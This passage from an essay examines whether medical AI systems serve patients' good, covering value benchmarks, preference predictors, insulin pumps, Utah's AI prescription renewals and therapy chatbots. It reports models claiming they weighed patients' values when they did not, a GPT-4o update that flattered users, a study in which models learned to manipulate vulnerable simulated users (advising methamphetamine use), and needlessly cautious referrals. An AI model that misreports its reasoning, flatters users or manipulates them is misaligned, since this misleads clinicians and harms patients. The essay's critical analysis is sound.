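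Real doctors presumably do better than 520, because they talk to their patients, but the improvement may be smaller than one would hope. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment explained regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. A uniform model could be an improvement on advice that varies with the doctor, but it would fail the same 300 people every time, and they would lose the chance of seeing a doctor whose beliefs happened to match their preferences.

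Hospitals could consult several models with different priorities and show doctors where their answers differ. This would at least reveal that a recommendation depends on values. However, somebody would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers, and a majority of models has no more authority than a single model to decide what happens to the violinist's hands.

### What benchmarks count as beneficence

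Another way to study a model's values is to test whether it recognises the ethical considerations in a case. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,648 questions. The 2,182 multiple-choice questions come from ethics textbooks, and the other 1,466 are open questions based on cases in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Another language model marks the answers to these open questions against an expert-checked list of points.

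Hong and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on beneficence, especially in the open cases, but their results support only half of this conclusion. The table gives percentage scores for three of the models.

| Model and type of question | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, multiple choice | 73.6 | 78.0 | **66.6** | 80.0 |
| OpenAI o3, open cases | 80.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
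| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 79.5 | 78.5 | **51.2** | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1, open cases | 71.4 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, multiple choice | 69.9 | 78.0 | **44.7** | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, open cases | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 65.5 |

Beneficence clearly has the lowest score of the principles in the multiple-choice questions, but it is level with the others in the open cases. The other models show much the same pattern. If the models really had trouble with beneficence, it should also show in the open cases, which are harder and more realistic.

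The multiple-choice questions may be part of the problem. One small model, Gemma3-27B, got only 15% of those on beneficence right. Random guessing among four options would get about 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone would not usually produce so low a score. Something in the questions may have drawn the model towards particular wrong answers, or its answers may reflect a different idea of beneficence from that of the people who wrote the answer key.

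The benchmark defines beneficence rather oddly. One of its criteria is whether a language model makes health professionals' work more efficient. Efficiency may benefit the hospital, and it may eventually help patients if doctors spend the saved time on them, but it isn't itself a benefit to the patient. The instructions to annotators also count "lowest cost" as part of beneficence. A low price benefits a patient who pays her own bill, but if the health service pays, cost is mainly a question of justice. One of the criteria for autonomy concerns the clinician's independence rather than the patient's. A model could therefore gain credit for beneficence or autonomy by being useful to staff.

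PrinciplismQA also rewards models for discussing the right considerations, which is different from weighing them correctly. In one case, doctors must choose between discharging a patient and restraining him, and an answer earns marks for identifying the conflict and comparing the options. VALUEPRISM suggests that discussing the considerations is easier than weighing them. On average, the models' answers mentioned 86% of the principles on the two sides of a dilemma, and the models then usually gave the same recommendation as before.

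### Rare diseases and fair shares

Zhao, Han and colleagues reported in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (August 2026) that models put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient. They gave 11 models 208 invented cases about rare diseases, each with two options that served different principles. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle. Most of these choices favoured equal distribution over prioritising the patients in greatest need.

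The study's design explains much of this result. Nearly all the cases involving justice described a committee deciding how to use scarce resources (324 of the 357 responses in one analysis), and a committee with a fixed budget ought to consider other patients. "Equality" also covered whether a treatment costing $2 million a year takes too large a share of the budget, a reasonable question for a committee. No doctors or ethicists answered the same cases, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen differently.

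In an analysis of three GPT models, the odds that a model chose the option that served autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was. Some of this difference is appropriate, but it means that a hospital could make the models defer more or less to patients by rewording its question.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the models consistently preferred autonomy when it conflicted directly with beneficence, whereas most of the models in VALUEPRISM gave beneficence more weight. The two studies used different cases and mostly different models, but it would still be unwise to treat a model's profile from one set of dilemmas as its fixed character.

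### When patients state their values

A model's default priorities would matter much less if it dropped them once a patient explained her own. Basu (2026) tested this in March in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two cases based on real medical notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. Twelve included a statement of the patient's preferences, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and one said that the patient had expressed no preference. Four models responded to every version of both cases, for a total of 104 trials.

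The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. Basu measured the effect of a preference as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|A_{\text{preference}} - A_{\text{none}}|}{4},$$

where $A$ is the rating and 4 is the largest possible change. The results were:

| Model | Rating with no preference | Average change in points | Sensitivity | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
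| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

The last column covers only the eight statements that should make treatment more or less aggressive. A wish to hear all the options, for example, has no obvious effect on how aggressive the treatment should be. The average changes amount to 13% to 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives a figure of 3% to 7%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

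The scale makes these changes, which Basu considers modest, look smaller than they are. A model that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction, so DeepSeek-R1's average change of 1.1 is more than half of what was possible. The averages also include the statements that were not supposed to affect aggressiveness. Not every preference should change the advice, either. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same heart test whether he values a long life or a comfortable one. Without doctors' answers to the same cases, we can't tell how large the changes should have been.

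GPT-5.2 and Claude did not change their recommendations in the expected direction for two of the eight statements, and Gemini did not for three. Yet all four models reported in every trial that they had taken the patient's values into account. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing from a model's report that its recommendation reflects her patient's priorities.

In VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues reworded the phrases in the cases that expressed values, and three models changed their usual answer less than 9% of the time. When the researchers reversed the meaning of those phrases, for instance so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, the models changed their answer 23% of the time. The models were evidently responding to the meaning, but they still gave their original answer about three times out of four, even though the researchers had chosen dilemmas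 in which both options were reasonable.

Basu also tried six prompts meant to make GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values. In the one case tested, making it score each treatment against several criteria, or state its default priorities first, raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity. The study is a small pilot with one run per condition, and the models graded themselves, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

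A hospital could easily run a similar test on its own system by entering the 82-year-old's case twice, once with his wish to reach his granddaughter's wedding and once with a wish to spend as few days as possible in a clinic. If the advice on dialysis is the same both times, his doctor should find out why before relying on the system.

A system can also fit a patient's values by changing them. Basu quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models may subtly steer patients towards certain values while they are still working out what they want. Someone just diagnosed with cancer often has no settled view on how to trade extra months of life against side effects. If a chatbot describes survival in detail and numbness in one line, she may come to give survival more weight, and the chatbot's advice would then pass a test of value-congruence.

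### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

A value-flexible system needs someone to state the values, but many of the hardest decisions concern patients who can't. If a stroke left the 82-year-old unable to communicate, his doctors would look for written instructions and then ask his family what he would have chosen.

Relatives often misjudge which treatments a patient would want. Researchers test this by asking a patient what he would choose in various imagined situations and asking a relative to guess his answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed such studies and found that relatives and other representatives guessed correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

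The same researchers then tried a simple rule based on what most people want. The rule predicted that a patient would accept treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It was right about as often as the relatives. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a fuller "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys of large numbers of people, along with a patient's characteristics, such as age and religion, to estimate what that patient would choose.

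Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but differ importantly in which patients they get wrong. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition and 20 would want it. A rule that predicts refusal for everybody is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about all 20 who would want the ventilator. Relatives who are right about 80% of each group are equally accurate overall, but they are wrong about 16 of the patients who would refuse and only four of those who would want it.

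The rule would let 20 people who wanted treatment die, and the relatives would let four die. But the relatives would put 16 people on ventilators against their wishes. Doctors can usually correct that mistake by withdrawing treatment if new evidence emerges, but they can't reverse a death. A hospital should therefore find out how often a predictor is wrong in each direction, and for which patients, before comparing it with families.

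### A predictor for one person

Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a more individual approach in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They suggested fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on material the patient produced or records of his choices, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. Doctors would then use the model to predict what he would want.

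In principle, such a predictor could recognise the unusual patients whom a survey misses. If the 82-year-old had written to a friend that his brother's last year on dialysis was no life at all, the letter would be far better evidence of his wishes than the average opinion of men his age. But most people write very little about ventilators or dialysis. When a patient's writing contains no relevant evidence, a language model will usually still answer, and its answer may reflect its own default priorities. The model's values would then be presented as the patient's, which is worse than presenting them openly as the model's.

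Researchers could check for this by training a separate predictor on each of many people and asking every predictor the same questions. If the answers barely differed, the predictors would be reproducing the model's defaults. If the answers did differ, researchers could compare them with what each person had said privately and with relatives' guesses. A personalised predictor should also have to be more accurate than the simple population rule, since only the predictor requires access to a patient's private correspondence.

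In both VALUEPRISM and Basu's study, models often kept to their recommendations even when told patients' preferences outright, which gives some reason for caution. But those models had only been prompted, and fine-tuning on someone's writing might have a stronger effect.

### Statistics, reasons and refusals

One objection to population-based predictors is that they rely on statistics instead of the patient's own reasons. The 82-year-old might refuse dialysis because of his brother, or because he wants to spend his days at home, but he wouldn't refuse it because 70% of men his age do. Deciding by the statistic seems to treat him as a member of a group instead of as a person with his own views.

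Defenders can reply that the statistic is only evidence of what he would choose. A daughter who says "he always hated hospitals" is also offering evidence, and hers may be less reliable. If respecting him means doing what he would have chosen, the decision should follow the best evidence. This is a good reply when he has left no trace of his reasons, but it is weaker when his family knows them, because a decision can match his choice by luck and still ignore what he cared about.

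A personalised predictor partly avoids the objection because it draws on his own words, but it could also generate a convincing reason that he never had. The predictor would be safer if it quoted the passages that support its answer, so that his family could judge whether the letter about his brother reflected a settled conviction or just a bad week.

The other main objection is that predictors encourage paternalism. A busy doctor might consult one instead of talking to a confused patient who could still express a wish. A hospital might question a prediction only when it disagreed with the doctors. The usual reply is to restrict predictors to patients who have lost the capacity to decide, let people opt out in advance, and use the predictions to advise families rather than replace them. These limits would help, but they depend on doctors judging capacity honestly. Some people also want their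 family to decide even if the family guesses badly, and a system that predicted only treatment choices would miss that preference.

Groll's view of refusals as demands also suggests that a predicted refusal doesn't bind doctors as the patient's own words would. If a predictor estimates a 90% chance that the 82-year-old would refuse dialysis, he still hasn't refused it, though the estimate gives his doctors a reason to think that dialysis would not fit his life.

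His doctors could therefore reasonably start dialysis for a limited period despite the prediction, if there was a fair chance that he would recover enough to tell them what he wanted.

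## Machines that treat without approval of each act

Some machines make treatment decisions too often, or too far from any clinic, for a clinician to approve each one. Automated insulin pumps are the most established example. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions, and chatbots now conduct something like psychotherapy with no therapist in the conversation. Doctors who start dialysis for a limited period, by contrast, see the patient several times a week, so they can stop the treatment if it goes badly.

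### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a complete lack can kill within days. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death within hours. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep.

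Suppose a teacher with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. The sensor estimates her glucose every five minutes from the fluid under her skin, and an algorithm predicts what it will be in half an hour. In the original version of Control-IQ, a widely used system, the pump then responds as follows:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
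| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Increases it, and may add a correction dose up to once an hour |

The pump deliberately gives less insulin than a full correction would take. If the algorithm predicts a glucose of 200, and one unit of insulin lowers the teacher's glucose by 45, bringing her down to 110 would take (200 − 110)/45 = 2 units. The pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units, after allowing for any earlier insulin still working. Injected insulin acts for hours and can't be removed, so it is safer to give too little and measure again in five minutes.

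The pump can give or withhold insulin, but it can't give her sugar, so if her glucose is already falling fast, it can only stop the insulin and sound an alarm. She still has to enter her meals, because insulin under the skin takes effect more slowly than food does. Her doctor chooses the main settings, and she can suspend the pump or turn off the automation at any time. But nobody approves each dose, which puts the pump past what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary.

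### Time in range

The usual measure of success is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A sensor that measures glucose every five minutes takes 288 readings a day, so if 202 of the teacher's readings are in range, she scores 70%, the usual goal for adults.

In the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, reported in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to the automated system or to a sensor and an ordinary pump. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day below 70. Nobody in either group had a low severe enough to require another person's help. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of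 acid in the blood, after the insulin tubing failed.

More recent trials have tested these systems on other patients. In 2025 Yogish Kudva and colleagues reported a 13-week trial in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who took insulin. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% among those who kept their usual method. Low blood sugar was rare in both groups.

Another 2025 trial by Kudva and colleagues is more informative about harm. It followed 82 people aged 65 or over with type 1 diabetes, for whom low blood sugar can lead to a fall and a broken hip. Each tried three systems in turn. With a sensor and an ordinary pump, they spent about 2.6% of the time with glucose below 70. A simpler device that only suspends insulin when it predicts a low cut this to about 1.7%, and full automation cut it to about 1.6%. So nearly all the protection from lows came from the simple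 rule of stopping insulin. Full automation's extra benefit was reducing highs, and it kept people in range for about two hours a day longer than the ordinary pump did. Here different parts of the machine avoid harm and do good, and researchers can test them separately.

### Whether the target matches the patient's good

Time in range is a proxy measure, and the ACCORD trial showed that lower glucose can come with more deaths. Still, it is a better proxy than most. Earlier trials showed that lowering average glucose in type 1 diabetes protects the eyes and kidneys. Roy Beck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from the largest of those trials and found that each 10-point drop in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. This association doesn't prove cause, and the trial measured glucose with seven finger-prick tests a day rather than a modern sensor, but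 the finding fits what doctors know about how the damage occurs.

The measure is flawed because it doesn't distinguish a glucose of 181 from one of 400, or 69 from 40. The teacher could score 70% on a day when her other readings were all around 200, or on a day when she spent an hour unconscious. Researchers therefore also report time below 70 and time below 54, which in effect measures non-maleficence separately.

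The right target also depends on the patient. Pregnant women aim for 63 to 140, because high glucose harms the baby. For frail older people, an international expert panel recommended spending only 50% of the time in range, but less than 1% below 70. If the 82-year-old had diabetes, a pump set to the standard target might do him less good than one set to allow higher readings.

Automated pumps improve glucose more, and more consistently, than they improve how people feel. Sybil McAuley and colleagues (2020) compared an automated pump with finger-prick tests and manual dosing in 120 Australian adults. Time in range was 15 percentage points higher with automation, and patients scored slightly better on positive feelings about life with diabetes. Their diabetes distress and sleep quality did not differ detectably, probably because the pump added alarms and maintenance, while the comparison group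 had no sensor to wake them. In a trial of 135 teenagers and young adults, Mary Abraham and colleagues (2021) found that automation raised time in range by 6.7 percentage points and quality of life with diabetes by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale.

The target and the patient's good usually move in the same direction, though not by the same amount. If the teacher's time in range rises from 60% to 71% and an alarm wakes her every night, her eyes are probably safer, but the lost sleep may make her days worse. A designer who looked only at glucose would see no reason to change the alarm.

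An automated insulin pump depends on the accuracy of its sensor. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low glucose readings, and said it had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. Many of those patients were probably dosing insulin themselves. But an automated pump connected to such a sensor would also withhold insulin from someone who needed it, and its records would show that it had prevented low blood sugar.

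### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system makes one decision about the woman's blood-pressure tablet every month or so, and has much less information about her than the pump has about the teacher's glucose. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, it confirms her identity, finds her existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about her medical history. The rest of its information comes from her answers. She pays $4, and the system only decides whether renewal is appropriate under its guidelines, without pursuing a measured health outcome.

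The list covers about 190 drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, depression and migraine. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce explains that the system may not handle controlled substances, start new drugs or change a treatment. It must pass cases to a physician if they are complex, fall outside the guidelines or involve conflicting information. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs, so the system can't renew the teacher's insulin. State officials have since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats, but blood thinners were still on the list in July.

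Utah planned to withdraw the doctors gradually, from approving each renewal in advance to reviewing it afterwards and, in a third phase, to checking only a random sample. (The sources disagree about the second phase. The state's letter implies that physicians will review every renewal, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they will check 10%.)

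The system has made slow progress towards independence. To leave the first phase, it has to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine classes of drug, or 2,250 in total, as Deseret News (2026) reported in April. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that journalists obtained from the state, which show that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. If those are the renewals that count, the first phase would take nearly three years at this rate, but the agreement lasts for one year. The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Nearly all the published evidence on Utah's program, which is famous for letting a machine prescribe without a doctor, comes from renewals that a doctor approved.

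### What the first results measure

According to the state's published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

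Doctronic prefers to cite a figure of 97% agreement, which includes every case in which either of two physicians agreed with the AI. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second physician had reviewed every case, they would probably have disagreed with some of the renewals that the first had approved.

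For every 100 requests, these percentages mean that:

- about 66 patients got a recommendation that the first physician accepted
- about 4 got one that only the second physician accepted
- about 2 got one that neither accepted
- about 19 went to a physician for good reason
- about 9 went to a physician unnecessarily

The system therefore made more needless referrals than recommendations that two doctors rejected. This balance is right for a new system, since a needless referral usually means a delay for the woman, while a bad renewal might put her in hospital. State officials called the caution "appropriate and welcome". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would prevent some needless referrals, but it could also increase the number of recommendations that doctors reject, and nobody can tell by how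 much from agreement rates alone.

By September reviewers had flagged 13 renewals in which both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. Out of fewer than 600, that would be a little over 2%, roughly what the earlier figures suggest. Doctronic reports no adverse events. On its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that after three months it had heard of no serious safety incidents, and that the disagreements it had seen carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team hired to attack the system found weaknesses that a determined user could exploit.

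The lack of reported injuries is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. A serious injury that happens once in 1,000 renewals would probably not have occurred yet in a few hundred. Doctors also caught the doubtful renewals before the pharmacy received them, so patients never experienced the machine's mistakes. A patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may not think to report it to an AI office.

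None of these figures measures benefit. The Office acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. To measure benefit, researchers would have to compare missed doses, blood pressure and hospital visits between people who used the system and similar people who didn't. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That suggests the AI's decisions resemble a doctor's, but if doctors renew too many old prescriptions without thinking, the AI could match them perfectly and do patients no good.

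### The dispute over the program

The state's case rests on access. Renewals make up about 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and delays in getting them lead to missed doses. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. Taken at face value, this implies about 37,500 deaths a year. However, Pavelle counted being unable to afford the medicine as friction, and a cheap renewal doesn't lower the medicine's price. The argument is strongest for someone who has no doctor nearby and runs out of tablets just before a weekend.

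Doctors object that a renewal is also a chance to notice changes. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. Blood thinners, for example, become dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer. The system asks about new illnesses, but an ulcer may bleed before the patient knows she has it. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello of Stanford worries that patients who skip the visit also miss preventive care. Mello has also said that most of the drugs on the list are low risk.

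Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests, but the public documents don't show that the system can access test results or doctors' notes, according to researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, whose criticism Nonalgorithmic reports. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The system asks about tests and refers some patients because they need new ones. But a patient who says her last thyroid test was fine may be thinking of one from three years ago. Giving the system access to her lab records would fix this more reliably than improving its language model.

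The patient or her pharmacist can stop a renewal by asking for a physician, and the state can stop the whole program at any time by ending the agreement. But according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the board that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice belongs to the patient. This respects the woman's autonomy, but it leaves out her own doctor, the person most likely to know that the tablet was a stopgap. Notifying him of each renewal would let him object without giving him a veto. The board called for the program's immediate suspension in April and the state refused, though the two have since set up a joint working group.

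Utah is expanding beyond Doctronic. Legion Health is allowed to renew some psychiatric drugs, and in October the state approved three more pilots. In one of them, an AI from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI must choose from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments and refer uncertain cases to physicians, according to Mesko's *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors still review every case. A wrong acne cream does limited damage, so prescribing from a short list of creams may be a safer place to start than renewing blood thinners, even though a first prescription sounds bolder.

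### The federal bill

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, sponsored the bill, and that the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. Schweikert's similar bill of 2023 never got out of committee. This one will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

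The bill doesn't specify which drugs an AI could prescribe or whether a physician would have to review its decisions, but its requirement of FDA approval would be stricter than Utah's arrangement. In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for authorisation. Makers of automated insulin pumps, by contrast, had to satisfy the FDA before selling them.

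### Therapy chatbots

A therapy chatbot has less information about its patient than either of the other machines. It reads what the user types but usually can't see that he is crying or drunk, or that he has stopped eating. Yet it can say almost anything. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on conversations that experts wrote to illustrate cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits.

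The trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks later, scores were down 7.9 and 4.2 points from the start of the trial. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

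A difference of about 3.5 points is useful, although doctors usually look for a change of 5 points before calling an individual patient's improvement meaningful. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list makes the treatment look better, because people in the Therabot group knew they were getting something new and had something to talk to for four weeks. The trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention and hope, because the comparison group didn't have an equally friendly chatbot that offered no therapy.

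Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in another 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence about a chatbot whose messages are read by trained people, but much weaker evidence about one that works without supervision. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists, though these ratings don't show whether such a bond needs a being that cares.

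Trials with stronger comparisons have had less impressive results. Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and 45% to 50% with the therapists. For women who could not see a therapist, the chatbot might still be a substantial benefit. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues gave 540 adults with anxiety or depression either a generative AI app or a digital workbook with similar exercises. People used the app 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, but on average the two groups improved about equally.

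### Engagement and the user's good

The McFadyen result matters because companies can measure use instantly but recovery only slowly. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to maximise visits. A lonely man who feels better after eight conversations and joins a football club contributes eight visits. If the chatbot instead becomes his only confidant, he may contribute 300 a year. Training would favour the second outcome even if no engineer intended it, because it strengthens whatever behaviour produces more visits.

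Ratings have a similar problem, since people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Flattery is only annoying when someone wants help with an email, but a person who believes that his family is plotting against him can be seriously harmed by agreement and may well give it a thumbs-up.

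Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom wanted therapeutic advice. One simulated user was recovering from methamphetamine addiction and struggling to stay awake at work, and the model told him to take a small dose. When only 2% of the users responded well to this kind of manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. But it means a company could test its chatbot on typical users, find nothing wrong, and miss the few it was harming.

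Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. It is still a good reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that a chatbot is helping.

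Therapists also have an interest in keeping clients, but professional rules and limited hours restrain them. A beneficent chatbot would need a substitute for these restraints. For example, its designers could reward it for improvement in symptoms several weeks after the last conversation, so that a user who recovered and left would count as a success.

### What the state laws prohibit

Illinois went furthest, with an August 2025 law that bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for help with records. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

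Nevada's law, also from 2025, prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, and prohibits professionals from using AI to deliver it directly. Utah, which lets AI renew prescriptions, regulates AI therapy less strictly. Its 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts advertising in conversations and the sale of users' data.

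The Illinois law probably prohibits some useful products along with the dangerous ones. A chatbot like Therabot would be illegal as an independent therapist, even after a successful trial. A general-purpose chatbot that thousands of people confide in may fall outside the law if its maker doesn't describe it as therapy. The law regulates what a company offers more than how the conversation affects the user. Utah's limits on advertising address the conflict of interest more directly, but they wouldn't stop a company from training its chatbot to keep people talking.

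### How soon mistakes show

The three machines differ most in what happens after a mistake.

| Machine | Task | When a mistake shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Dosing one drug towards a glucose target | Usually within hours | Usually, with sugar or more insulin |
| Prescription renewal | Deciding whether to renew one of about 190 drugs | In days or months, or never | The pharmacy can cancel the prescription, but a bleed may do permanent damage |
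| Therapy chatbot | Replying to anything the user types | Perhaps never | A later reply can correct bad advice, but not what the user did because of it |

The pump gives the most doses and has the best evidence, for related reasons. Its task is narrow, so researchers could agree on what to measure. It is also the only one of the three that routinely measures the effect of its own treatment, and because the next reading arrives in five minutes, it can correct most of its errors before they harm the patient. It can't sense some failures, such as a faulty sensor or blocked tubing, so the patient has to notice them.

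Prescription renewal is also a fairly narrow task, but the system gets no feedback unless somebody checks on the patient. A wrong renewal of the woman's tablet could go unnoticed for 90 days, and the system might then renew it again. The state could reduce this risk cheaply by having the system ask her for a home blood-pressure reading two weeks after each renewal, and by limiting riskier drugs to 30 days at a time.

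Outcomes are hardest to judge for a therapy chatbot, because a user who stops replying may have recovered, given up or died. Therabot's researchers could tell these outcomes apart because they had enrolled the users and followed them for eight weeks. A company that has only account records will count all three as lost customers.

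## Whether a machine without care can be beneficent

Therabot's users felt about as close to it as patients usually feel to human therapists, but there is no good reason to think that it cared about any of them. Whether this matters depends on whether the duty to act for a patient's good means only doing what in fact benefits her or also doing it for her sake.

Suppose two women wake in pain after the same hip operation. A devoted nurse gives one of them the right dose of morphine, a machine gives the other the same dose, and both women are soon asleep. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the machine was beneficent.

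### Beneficence as a property of acts

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that the rightness of an act doesn't depend on its motive. He chose the word "beneficence" over "benevolence" to make clear that we have a duty to do certain things, not to do them from certain motives. His main argument was that we can't summon a motive at will, and we have no duty to do what we can't. An exhausted nurse who dislikes her patient can't make herself feel kindly when the morphine is due, but she can and should still give it.

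On this view the machine did what beneficence requires. Ross could add that the nurse's act was morally better because it came from kindness, but she owed her patient only the act.

A morphine tablet also relieves pain, but nobody calls it beneficent. Unlike the tablet, the machine selects a dose to suit the patient's condition, which is at least something like acting. Even so, Ross was writing about people who can recognise a duty, and the machine probably can't. It seems safest to say that the machine's conduct satisfies a duty that belongs to the hospital.

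### Acting for the patient's sake

The Roman philosopher Seneca argued in *On Benefits* that a benefit lies in the giver's intention. He described a man who stabbed a tyrant and happened to cut open the tyrant's abscess, which cured him. For Seneca, the attacker had done the tyrant no kindness, because he meant to harm him.

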